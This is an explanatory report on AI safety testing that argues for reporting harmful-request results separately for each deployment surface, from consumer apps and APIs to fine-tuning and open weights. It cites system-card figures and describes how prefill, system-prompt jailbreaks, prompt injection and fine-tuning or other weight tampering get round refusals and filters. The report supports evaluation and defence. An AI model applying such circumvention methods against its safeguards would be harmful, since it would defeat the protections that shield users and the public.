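# Reporting AI model safety separately for each deployment surface and access level

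## What a deployment surface is and what each one lets a user control

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the companies that build one usually offer it in several forms. The same model may answer questions in a chat app, run behind an interface (an API) that developers call from their own programs, be trained further on a customer's data, or be released as a file that anyone can download. Each of these is a deployment surface. Two people on the same surface can have different access levels. One may control or see more than the other, or the provider may have lifted some protections for one of them. Safety testers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful responses, and the count depends on the surface and access level they used. Separate reporting means testing each combination that matters and publishing a result for each, instead of one score for the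 model.

Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, says in its *System Card* (2026) for the two models that they have identical weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's output. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser protections in biology and cybersecurity, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can access it directly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards.

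The idea that risk depends on access as well as on weights is older than these products. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed variables that change the risk of a deployment, including whether users can reach all of the model's capabilities, whether they can fine-tune it, and how closely the provider monitors its outputs.

### One sequence of text

The model receives a conversation in an app as a single sequence of text. Software on the provider's server joins the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), the user's messages and the model's earlier answers in order, with a marker before each to show who is speaking. The last marker opens the model's turn. The model then predicts the next word or word fragment, the software adds it to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker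 that closes the turn.

Much of the control a surface gives a user is over parts of this sequence. An app user writes only the user's turns, while an API customer writes nearly all of it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Safety best practices*, shows a sample request containing a list of messages, each labeled with a role. This format lets a developer insert "earlier answers" that the model never gave. Anthropic has slightly limited this freedom. When a developer sends back a record of the model's reasoning, its API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages behind that reasoning are unchanged. Anthropic says it is concerned about illicit copying of its models, and a developer can still edit the history by leaving out the reasoning.

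Some surfaces give the user more control. With prefill, the user writes the start of the model's current answer and the model continues it. Raw completion has no speaker markers, and the model continues whatever text it receives.

### Refusal training, safety filters and account monitoring

Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. A safety filter is a separate classifier or probe that blocks or reroutes requests or answers. The provider can switch a filter off for one customer without retraining the model. Someone who has the weights but not the filter is protected only by the refusal training.

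OpenAI added classifiers of this kind with GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a check that can hold back an answer before the user sees any of it, in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead reroutes requests on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the filter would sometimes catch harmless requests. Testers who save only the text of the answers could mistakenly attribute Opus 5's refusals or lapses to Fable 5.

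Account monitoring depends on a user's history. When an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may run extra checks on all later requests from that account, whatever their subject. Activity in Codex can also affect the account's use of ChatGPT. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful prompts from one account may therefore measure a stricter product than a new user would get.

The provider's own system prompt is also a protection, though a weak one, because it is only text at the start of the model's input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did on the bare API. Those instructions are absent when a developer calls the API directly.

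### The surfaces in turn

| Deployment surface | What the user controls | Protections that remain | Can the provider see and withdraw the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The user's turns, sometimes saved preferences | Provider's system prompt, refusal training, safety filters, account monitoring | Yes; it can suspend the account |
| API with a developer's system prompt | Developer: system prompt, tools, earlier turns. Developer's customers: usually their own turns only | Refusal training, safety filters, account monitoring, and whatever the developer adds | Yes, within the limits of the data contract; it can block an organisation, or one end user if the developer identifies them |
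| API with prefill | All of the above and the start of the model's answer | The same, with refusal training on weaker ground | As for the API |
| Raw completion | The whole text, without speaker markers | Safety filters if a provider runs the model; refusal training, less reliably | Only if the provider runs the model |
| Fine-tuning service | The training data, then the usual API controls | Safety filters and monitoring; as much refusal training as the new data leaves intact | Yes; it holds the weights and can switch the model off |
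| Vetted access | As for the API, with some filters lifted | Refusal training, the remaining filters, identity checks, monitoring | Yes; it can end the approval |
| Third-party hosting | Whatever the host allows | Refusal training; filters vary with the host | The host can; the model's developer depends on its contract with the host |
| Open weights | Everything, including the weights | Refusal training, until someone trains it away | No |

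Providers sometimes depart from these usual arrangements. In a consumer app, the provider makes nearly every choice, including whether the model reasons before it answers. For example, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 5 on claude.ai only with reasoning on, while API customers could turn it off.

On the API, much of the protection becomes the developer's job. OpenAI's best-practice guide recommends a free moderation tool, log-ins, limits on input length and human review of outputs, but developers can ignore all of it. OpenAI also needs the developer's help to trace misuse to a person. It recommends but does not require that each request include a safety identifier, which is a scrambled username that stays the same over time. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may suspend the whole organisation unless identifiers allow it to suspend a single end user. After a high-confidence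 violation of its biology and chemistry rules, OpenAI rejects all future GPT-5 requests under that identifier and has no way to unblock it. OpenAI leaves it to the developer to stop the same person from opening a new account.

How much the provider sees also depends on the contract. Some API customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their requests. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 do not allow this for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 without express permission, and set a 30-day retention period.

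Prefill is disappearing from the newest hosted models. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a help page from 2025, recommended prefill for controlling output formats and keeping role-play characters consistent. Prefill also helps attackers, because a model is less likely to refuse once its answer has begun. Anthropic now returns an error for any prefill on Fable 5.2, although it still measured susceptibility to prefill for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI's old completion models seem to be gone too, but the evidence is weak. A user's list in the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated* gives their shutdown date as 28 September 2026. If the list is right, raw completion is now mostly limited to open-weight models.

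Fine-tuning services are also shrinking. OpenAI will restrict self-serve creation of new training jobs from 6 January 2027. According to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. So these models will outlast the service that made them and will still need tests.

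The main difficulty with vetted access is knowing how far the provider has relaxed its safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage of its system card as relaxing "certain" safeguards and in another as having none, which are different configurations to test. Some users can also reach the model without being vetted. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, so they can use the less restricted configuration through a product with one narrow purpose.

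Third-party hosts differ in the controls they offer. Claude Fable 5.2 is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, and Google Cloud has two versions, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. The controls on these platforms differ in small ways. For example, Amazon Bedrock still accepts an older computer-use tool that every other platform rejects for this model. Other hosts leave filtering to the customer. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide to a service at the University of California, San Diego, explains how developers can use an open-weight filter model to check each request against a policy they write, a step without which requests are not filtered.

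Open weights give the user all the controls, including prefill and raw completion. The developer cannot recall the weights after release. Testing is easier in one respect, because the released file stays the same, whereas a provider can change a hosted model without notice.

### One request on three surfaces

Anthropic lets all users ask Claude Opus 5 to search source code for security bugs. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, which are in machine-readable form without their source code. Some of these requests are for maintenance, but Anthropic blocks them on the grounds that attackers use the technique more often.

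In the consumer app, a safety filter flags and blocks the request, so it hardly matters whether the model would have helped. The attempt can also count against the user's account.

A vetted security firm may get a different result from the same weights. Anthropic's filters block a "high-risk dual use" tier of cyber requests only for users with general access. Finding bugs in compiled programs has both legitimate and harmful uses, which suggests it belongs to that tier. If it does, the filter lets the firm's request through, and only refusal training could stop the model from answering. Anthropic still knows who made the request and can end the firm's access.

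If a person runs an open-weight model on their own computer and gives it the same request, no filter runs unless they install one, and there is no account for a company to suspend. The model may refuse because of its training, but the person can rephrase the request without limit, prefill the answer or retrain the model. A test in the app would mainly measure the filter, so it would provide almost no evidence about this case.

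### Three rates

Testers summarise such results with a few rates. For example, a tester might have 200 harmful requests and 100 acceptable ones on sensitive subjects. When the tester simply asks, the model gives real help with 6 of the harmful requests. Its harmless response rate, which counts safe redirections as well as refusals, is therefore 194/200, or 97%. The model also declines 3 of the 100 acceptable requests, an over-refusal rate of 3%. Testers should report both rates, because a model that declined everything would have a harmless response rate of 100%.

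The attack success rate instead measures how often a deliberate method of getting round the protections works. If an attack obtains harmful answers to 12 of the 200 requests with one attempt at each, and to 50 when the tester allows ten, the rate is 6% at one attempt and 25% at ten. A rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. The second figure can't be calculated from the first. If every attempt had the same independent 6% chance, ten attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.94<sup>10</sup>, or about 46%, of requests. In practice, requests differ and the attack never works on some of them, which lowers the figure, while attackers who learn from their failures raise it. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls per session, saw when a filter had blocked it, and could rewind to try again.

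The denominator of an attack success rate needs the same care. Anthropic (2026) summarises two tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one, measured per target, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases. In the other, measured per attempt, an automated attacker ran 54 scenarios 200 times each, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded. As many as ten of the 10,800 attempts could therefore have succeeded. If ten did, each in a different scenario, the attacker beat 19% of the scenarios.

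### From model cards to system cards

The documents that report these rates began as the one- to two-page records that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed to accompany trained models. Each record would state the model's intended uses and break down its performance by groups of people, by instrument (the camera, for a face detector) and by environment, such as lighting or humidity. In the paper's example, a classifier that detects smiles, false detections were much more common for older men than for other groups, and an overall figure would not have shown this difference. Of these categories, environment is the closest to a deployment surface.

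A chat product's behaviour also depends on filters, system prompts and access rules, and the system card expanded the report to cover these. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic says its system cards cover a new model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decisions about how to deploy it. The term is still used loosely. The list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changes "model card" to "system card" on one page and then refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". The tests in a system card also do not always cover the whole system. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic measured the harmless response rate without the real-time probes and monitoring that it uses in production.

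## Deciding which surfaces need their own test

A tester first needs a list of what the provider offers, with one entry for each combination of surface and access level. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form that is a useful start. Companies that sign the code must document every method of distribution in the EU, such as an enterprise product, a public API or an open-source repository, and the level of model access each one gives. As examples of levels, the form gives weights-level access and black-box access, where the user can only send inputs and read outputs. These levels are too coarse for safety testing, because a chat app and an API with prefill would both count as black-box.

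### Making the inventory

A fuller inventory takes four steps:

1. List every route to the model, including third-party hosts, narrow products that run on it and fine-tuned copies that customers already use.
2. Split a route wherever two of its users have different controls or protections.
3. Record what the user of each entry controls: their own turns, the system prompt and earlier turns, the start of the answer, the speaker markers, tools, training data or weights.
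4. Record the snapshot and every protection that acts on a request.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts protections by how much control over the deployment they require, which helps with the last step. Protections trained into the weights go wherever the weights go. When another company hosts the model, though, the tester has to ask whether filters and account suspensions are in place.

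Some entries should cover two models together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that a person with a strong, protected model and a weak, unprotected one can complete harmful tasks that they could not complete with either alone.

### The inclusion rule

Suppose a user of surface A can do everything that a user of surface B can, and A has no protection that B lacks. Any attack that works on B then works on A too, because the attacker can repeat it there, so A is at least as exposed as B. A includes B when C(A) ⊇ C(B) and P(A) ⊆ P(B), where C is the set of controls a surface gives its users and P is the set of its protections.

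The idea comes from software security. In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) describe a program by the methods through which data enters or leaves it, its communication channels, and the stored data an attacker can reach. One program has a larger attack surface than another if it has everything the other has in all three sets and something extra in at least one. They prove that, "everything else being equal", every potential attack on the program with the smaller surface is also a potential attack on the one with the larger surface. For a language model, "everything else" includes the snapshot, the tools and how well each shared protection works.

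The rule does not rank every pair of surfaces. A customer of a fine-tuning service controls the training data but is still subject to every filter. A vetted security firm may have one filter lifted but cannot train the model. Neither surface provides all the access the other does, so both need a test.

Giving each control a number of points and adding them up may not settle such cases reliably, because surfaces such as a fine-tuning service and a vetted API differ so much. Manadhata and colleagues also propose a weighted sum, which they expect to work for similar programs, but they note that it can rank programs wrongly. A program with 1,000 entry points worth 1 each gets a higher total than a program with a single entry point worth 999, although the first is intuitively more secure.

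### Eight surfaces, three tests

An imaginary provider offers one snapshot on eight surfaces. Account monitoring is the same on all of them, and none of them has tools.

| Surface | What the user controls | Protections on a request | Surfaces that directly include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Own turns | Provider's system prompt, refusal training, biology and cyber filters | API |
| A shop's chatbot | Own turns | Shop's system prompt, refusal training, both filters | API |
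| API | System prompt and all turns | Refusal training, both filters | API with prefill, both vetted surfaces |
| Cloud host's API | Same as API | Same as API | API (each includes the other) |
| API with prefill | Same as API, plus the start of the answer | Same as API | Fine-tuning service |
| Fine-tuning service | Same as API with prefill, plus training data | Both filters, and whatever refusal training survives | None |
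| Vetted cyber access | Same as API | Refusal training, biology filter | None |
| Vetted biology access | Same as API | Refusal training, cyber filter | None |

The fine-tuning service and the two vetted surfaces have no surfaces above them, so testing these three covers the exploitable risk of all eight. The provider may screen training data, but the fine-tuning service still includes the surfaces below it if its customers can also call the model without fine-tuning. The table leaves out identity checks for vetted users because they determine who gets access and don't affect requests after that.

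Small changes to the products can change which surfaces need their own test. If the app could search the web and the API could not, the app would need its own test. If the provider also released the weights, they would be a ninth surface that includes all the others, and the rule would require only that surface to be tested. This would be a poor plan, because an attacker who has retrained the model on their own computer, with no filter, will succeed so often that the result gives almost no information about the app.

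### What the rule leaves open

Inclusion is most useful for showing that a freer surface is at least as vulnerable as a more restricted one. If testers find an attack that succeeds on 20% of harmful requests in the app, they know without another test that the API is at least that exposed. It is harder to use a low success rate on the freer surface to show that the restricted one is safe. If the best attack that testers found on the fine-tuning service succeeds on 30% of requests, a better one may exist, and it might also work in the app. How reassuring a low rate is therefore depends on how thoroughly testers searched for attacks.

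The rule also doesn't provide an estimate of what ordinary users will experience. Most people do not attack the model, and their harmless response rate in the app may be far better than the bound. Over-refusal can even be worse on a surface with more filters, because each filter is another chance to block an acceptable request. The imaginary provider should therefore also test the consumer app, bringing the total to four tests.

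### Whether one surface predicts another

A tester would also want to know how closely results on different surfaces agree. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt attacks, which any user can try, with model tampering, which changes a model's weights or internal activations. Most tampering requires access to the weights, though a fine-tuning service also allows some.

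They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, here of dual-use biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for 65 in total. They then tried five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on every model and measured how much its score rose on a multiple-choice biology test.

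The original model scored 70%. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, and the most successful prompt attack raised this only to between 27% and 39%. A tester who tried only prompt attacks would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. The most successful tampering attack raised seven of the eight versions to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but unlearning had badly damaged its ability to write fluently.

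Fine-tuning on biology papers also gave a good cautious estimate for attacks that the tester had not tried. The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supplied a private attack that most of the authors could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The exceptions do not contradict the inclusion rule, because the experiment ran each attack alone, while a person who can fine-tune a model can also use the prompt attack.

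Predicting which models are weakest is a separate problem from finding a cautious estimate. The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so one or two of them could stand in for the rest. Tampering attacks generally correlated less strongly, both with prompt attacks and with each other. Two mild ones tracked the private attack best, namely pruning, which deletes the least important weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text. Adding tampering results to a statistical model improved its predictions of the worst prompt attack (with four predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83), but did not consistently improve its predictions of the average one.

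These results apply narrowly. Every model came from the same 8-billion-parameter original, and the main experiment tested removed knowledge, whereas most products rely on refusal. Che and colleagues also ran a smaller test on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse. Fine-tuning beat the prompt attacks on those eight, but with so few models they found no clear correlation. Tampering did not generally beat a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Success on the biology test only weakly predicted results on a separate biology evaluation from the UK institute. The study is good evidence for using fine-tuning to stress-test bare weights, but because no model had a safety filter around it, the study provides no basis for estimating how a filtered app will perform.

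Results may not carry over even from one system prompt to another. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack fixed and gave seven small open-weight models ordinary system prompts that described a personality. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 58% in one case and fell from 54% to 2% in another. These are older models, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the system prompt. Still, a tester who uses the API with an empty system prompt has not covered the app, even though the API can run the app's prompt. The test has to include that prompt too.

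### What access the testers need

Testers need at least as much access as the users of the surface they are testing, and often more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts black-box access with white-box access, which lets an auditor inspect the weights and fine-tune the model. It also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

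An auditor with only black-box access can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. The inclusion rule depends on knowing which protections each surface has, so an outside tester needs the provider's deployment details even to decide what to test. Fine-tuning tests require even more access. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies let auditors run such tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or on the company's premises. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has since published a matrix of types of access to closed models and their risks.

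*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access than the audit study from the same year. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This is right for measuring how often ordinary app users encounter unsafe behavior, and access to the weights would add little there. But black-box queries are not enough to establish the worst that a customer could do with a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues are correct that auditors should state what access they had in either case, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a good result reflects a safe model or a weak test.

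### The objection from cost

Surfaces are only one of the things that vary. If each of the eight surfaces can have five system prompts, ten languages, four sets of tools, and reasoning on or off, there are 3,200 combinations. A test with 200 harmful requests and ten attempts at each takes 2,000 calls, so testing every combination takes 6.4 million. Someone then has to grade the answers and repeat the whole process for the next snapshot.

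Besides the cost, spreading a fixed budget over 3,200 combinations makes each test shallow. Attackers can work on one weak point for weeks, and the team may miss what a patient search of one surface would have found. The team also can't test each setting once and add up the effects, because a setting's effect can depend on the attack. When Park and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a system prompt describing a conscientious personality, the success rate of one attack rose by 56 percentage points, another by 4 and a third not at all.

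This argument is convincing against testing the full grid, but much weaker against separate tests for the surfaces that matter. The inclusion rule has already reduced eight surfaces to four, and the grid to 1,600 combinations. For exploitable risk, the tester does not need a rate for each combination, because an attacker who controls the language and the system prompt will choose whichever settings work best. The tester can look for those settings with an automated search that changes them as it goes and makes most of its attempts where it is succeeding.

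Testing for ordinary use requires random sampling. Suppose the team tests 100 of the 1,600 combinations at random, and none has a rate above the agreed limit. If each test is accurate, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all combinations exceed the limit, since 0.97<sup>100</sup> is roughly 0.05. But 3% of 1,600 is 48 combinations, and an attacker needs only one, so sampling can't replace the search for combinations that exceed the limit.

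Some of the most informative tests also take little compute. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, developing a fine-tuning attack took at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the model, by their count, while the two prompt attacks that used gradients took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes. They also looked for sets of three attacks that would predict the result of the worst prompt attack. The five most accurate sets explained between 59% and 82% of the variation, and each contained at least one tampering attack. Some of the sets included one of the strongest prompt attacks, which made the prediction easier. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks, defences and standard measurements in one toolkit, so teams need not build such tests from scratch.

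*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) proposes estimating a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks from its behaviour on fewer probes than a full evaluation requires. The method compares different models, so a team would have to check whether it also works for different surfaces of the same model.

Bushnaq, Stix and Hobbhahn, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argue that auditing should be proportional to a system's capabilities and to what it has the means to do. On that principle, a small model without tools may need only one or two tests, while a frontier model needs tests of the most widely used surface and of every surface that isn't included in another. The remaining surfaces stay in the inventory, each marked as inferred and listed with the tested surface that stands in for it.

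## Testing the consumer app and the API with different system prompts

The same weights can give quite different results in an app and on an API, and the system prompt is the easiest cause to isolate. The tester sends the same requests to one model snapshot twice, first with an empty system prompt, then with the prompt from the provider's app. If nothing else changes, any difference larger than chance comes from the prompt.

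### Running the comparison

When comparing runs with different system prompts, the tester has to keep the same harmful and acceptable requests, languages, tools, filters and thinking setting (reasoning on or off). The tester also has to use the same grader, usually another model that applies a written rubric, and should not tell it which run an answer came from.

If testers send every request in both runs, they can compare the results request by request. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 73 of 2,000 harmful requests through the bare API and on 29 with the app's prompt. The harmless response rate rises from 96.35% to 98.55%. If 19 requests get harmful help in both runs, the prompt has prevented harmful help on 54 requests and caused it on 10 others.

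Let b be the number of requests that fail only on the bare API, c the number that fail only with the prompt, and n the total. The difference between the two failure rates is (b − c)/n, here 2.2 percentage points. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or about 0.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.0 points. The two rates don't show the 10 requests that fail only with the prompt. A tester should read the answers to those requests, because they may reveal an instruction that backfires.

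Measuring over-refusal requires a large set of acceptable requests because it is rare. A model that refuses 0.09% of acceptable requests will refuse about one in a set of 1,000.

Conversations are harder to compare. For its multi-turn tests, Anthropic has policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The simulated user reacts to each answer, so the two runs diverge after the first exchange. The tester can keep the description, the simulating model and the range of conversation lengths the same, but still has to repeat each scenario many times to average out the differences.

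### Claude Opus 5 on the API and in the app

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports most of its harmful-request test results separately for the API without a system prompt and for claude.ai with a near-final version of the app's prompt. Safety filters were off in both. The single-turn requests covered 16 policy areas in English, French, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin Chinese. Each cell in the table below gives the API result first and the claude.ai result second. The last three columns show the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

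| Model | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate | Child safety | Suicide and self-harm | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% | 86% / 99% | 69% / 90% | 91% / 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% | 88% / 96% | 63% / 90% | 91% / 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 98.51% | 0.01% / 0.49% | 88% / 96% | 58% / 96% | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% / not offered | 0.03% / not offered | 89% / not offered | 54% / not offered | 93% / not offered |
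| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% / 98.79% | 0.35% / 0.55% | 89% / 96% | 61% / 85% | 90% / 93% |

Opus 5 gave harmful help on 3.66% of harmful requests through the API and 1.46% in the app, a 60% drop, while over-refusal rose about fivefold. Across 10,000 harmful and 10,000 acceptable requests, the app would give 220 fewer harmful answers and 38 more needless refusals than the API. Real traffic is less balanced. Across 10,000 sensitive requests of which only 1 in 100 were harmful, the app would give about 2 fewer harmful answers and still about 38 more needless refusals. That may be a good trade when the harm is serious, but the percentage changes alone aren't enough to judge it.

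The gaps were much larger in conversations. Opus 5 gave harmless responses to single child-safety requests 100% of the time on both surfaces, so testing only single requests would have shown no difference. In longer conversations on the API, it sometimes accepted an innocent explanation and gave too much detail before the user's intent became clear. Anthropic says these failures were concentrated on the API and that it wrote instructions into the app's system prompt to address them.

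It did the same for self-harm. The updated prompt tells the model not to name methods, not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort, to keep answers short where appropriate, and to remember that it cannot diagnose mental health conditions. Anthropic encourages API developers to add similar safeguards if their users may include minors, bad actors or people in distress. This is only advice, and the API column shows the results when a developer adds none.

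The prompt may not account for all of the Opus 5 gap. The API figures average results with thinking on and off, while the app figures are for thinking on only. If the API's harmless response rate were 97.0% with thinking on and 95.7% with it off, the average would be about the published 96.34%, but the prompt would account for only 1.5 of the 2.2 points. Anthropic's table gives only the average, so readers can't correct for this difference.

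Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like previous editions, are one underlying model with different safeguards. If that holds for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, their bare API rows are two measurements of the same model. The scores are close on single requests but differ by 4 points on self-harm conversations and 5 on elections. Sonnet 5's election score was 4 points worse in the app than on the API, which is no larger than the 5-point election difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

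### Later models

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 makes a cleaner comparison, because thinking was on for both surfaces. The gap was wider:

| Claude Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |
| Self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |

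The prompt cut harmful answers by about 90%, though the test counts fairly mild answers as harmful. Anthropic says that it grades this test conservatively, and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. The API column therefore doesn't show that 5% of harmful requests get dangerous help.

The model names in this card can also mislead readers. Where Anthropic distinguishes them in its harmlessness tests, "Mythos 5.1" means the bare API and "Fable 5.1" means claude.ai. Elsewhere, they refer to versions with looser and tighter filters, respectively. A reader who misses this could attribute the effect of a system prompt to the filters, which were off in those tests.

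An app result can also change after publication. Fable 5's harmless response rate on claude.ai is 98.51% in the July card and 99.54% in the September card, while its API rate is 96.94% in both. Anthropic attributes differences between cards to routine updates of its evaluations, but a change in the requests or the grader would probably have changed the API rate too, so a revised app prompt seems a likelier cause. Testers should save the full prompt with the results.

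Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 also had a slightly lower harmless response rate than its predecessor, Opus 5, on single requests through the bare API, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. For requests that could reinforce disordered eating, the API rate was 95.64%, against 96.89% for Opus 5. In the app, the difference between the two models was within the margin of error. Opus 5.5 was also more likely to judge a user's body from a photograph, but the app's existing prompt reduced this behavior.

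The gap between the app and the API can shrink when a newer model does by default what the system prompt used to make it do. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same task, written from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% on the API and 95.7% on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% and 99.0%, reducing the gap from 9.5 points to 1.1.

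The same test also measured how often the model acknowledges other points of view, and here the gap between the API and the app grew. Sonnet 5 did so in 45.7% of cases on the API and 52.9% in the app, and Sonnet 5.5 in 41.4% and 60.2%. A tester therefore can't use the gap for one release or one measure to estimate the gap for another.

The app has no consistent advantage over the API in election conversations. In Anthropic's test, a simulated user tries over several messages to get help with tasks such as targeting voters by psychological profile or spreading invented claims. Claude Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately in 99% of these conversations on the API and 98% in the app. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93% on the API and 87% in the app.

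When Anthropic introduced this test with Opus 5, it ran 12 scenarios ten times each. At 120 conversations per surface, Haiku 5.5's gap comes to about one conversation. The 95% margin of error on Haiku 4.5's six-point gap would be nearly 8 points if conversations were independent, and it would be wider because conversations from the same scenario resemble each other. So there is little evidence that the prompt makes election conversations worse, and no sign that it helps them as much as it helps self-harm conversations. The additions to the prompt that Anthropic describes for Opus 5 mostly concern mental health and child safety, which would fit this pattern.

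### Grok 4's two columns

Like Anthropic, xAI reports results separately by surface. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (last updated August 2025) has separate columns for the company's API and its consumer apps, which it calls Grok 4 Web. To test refusals, xAI wrote thousands of requests with clear criminal intent in six languages and measured how often the model answered. It then repeated the test with a jailbreak, text meant to get around the model's refusals, in either the user's message or the system prompt.

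| Test | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | blank |
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks that involve using tools | 0.14 | blank |
| AgentDojo: successful hijacking of an agent | 0.02 | blank |
| Dishonesty; political bias; sycophancy | 0.43; 0.36; 0.07 | no column |
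| MakeMeSay: manipulating another model | 0.12 | blank |
| BioLP-Bench: finding errors in biology protocols | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| VCT: virology laboratory problems | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| WMDP: biology; chemistry | 0.87; 0.83 | 0.88; 0.85 |
| WMDP: cybersecurity | 0.79 | blank |
| CyBench: hacking challenges | 0.43 | blank |

One of the blanks is unavoidable because users of Grok 4 Web can't supply the system prompt that the attack requires. AgentDojo's original tasks are set in the system prompt, which may explain AgentDojo's blank too. xAI gives no reason for the others. Political bias is the strangest omission, because xAI reports it only for the API but says that Grok's biases could affect public debate on X, the social network where Grok runs.

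The Web score on VCT was 11 points higher than the API score. xAI had removed its safeguards for these capability tests and doesn't explain the difference. A model's capabilities, as well as its refusals, may therefore differ between a consumer app and the API.

The published figures in the API column also seem to include a protective system prompt, since xAI says that bias and sycophancy on the API fell "after including our system prompt mitigation". xAI reports that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt made the model refuse harmful requests far more often, but it gives no rate without the policy. Developers therefore can't tell from the card how much protection they would lose by leaving it out.

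Rounding also hides harmful answers, since a reported rate of 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%, or up to 9 harmful answers in 2,000 requests. The card is still useful as an early example of the format, and its separate row for jailbreaks in the system prompt covers an attack that Anthropic's two columns leave out.

Anthropic's cards also have gaps. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran a test of demographic bias only without a system prompt, and a test of malicious coding requests only with the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. The model refused 89% of the malicious requests. Neither result shows how the system prompt affects the model's behavior.

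### The same instructions as protection and attack

A provider can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, so the prompt is a convenient place to fix problems found late. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic says that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely fixed these problems, along with weaknesses in child safety. The updates did not apply to the API unless developers copied them. In the July results, Fable 5 handled 58% of self-harm conversations appropriately through the API, compared with 96% in the app.

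If a provider fixes a safety problem by changing the app's system prompt and then tests only the app, it will conclude that the problem is solved, even though it remains in the API without that prompt. If it tests only the API without a system prompt, it will think the app is less safe than it is.

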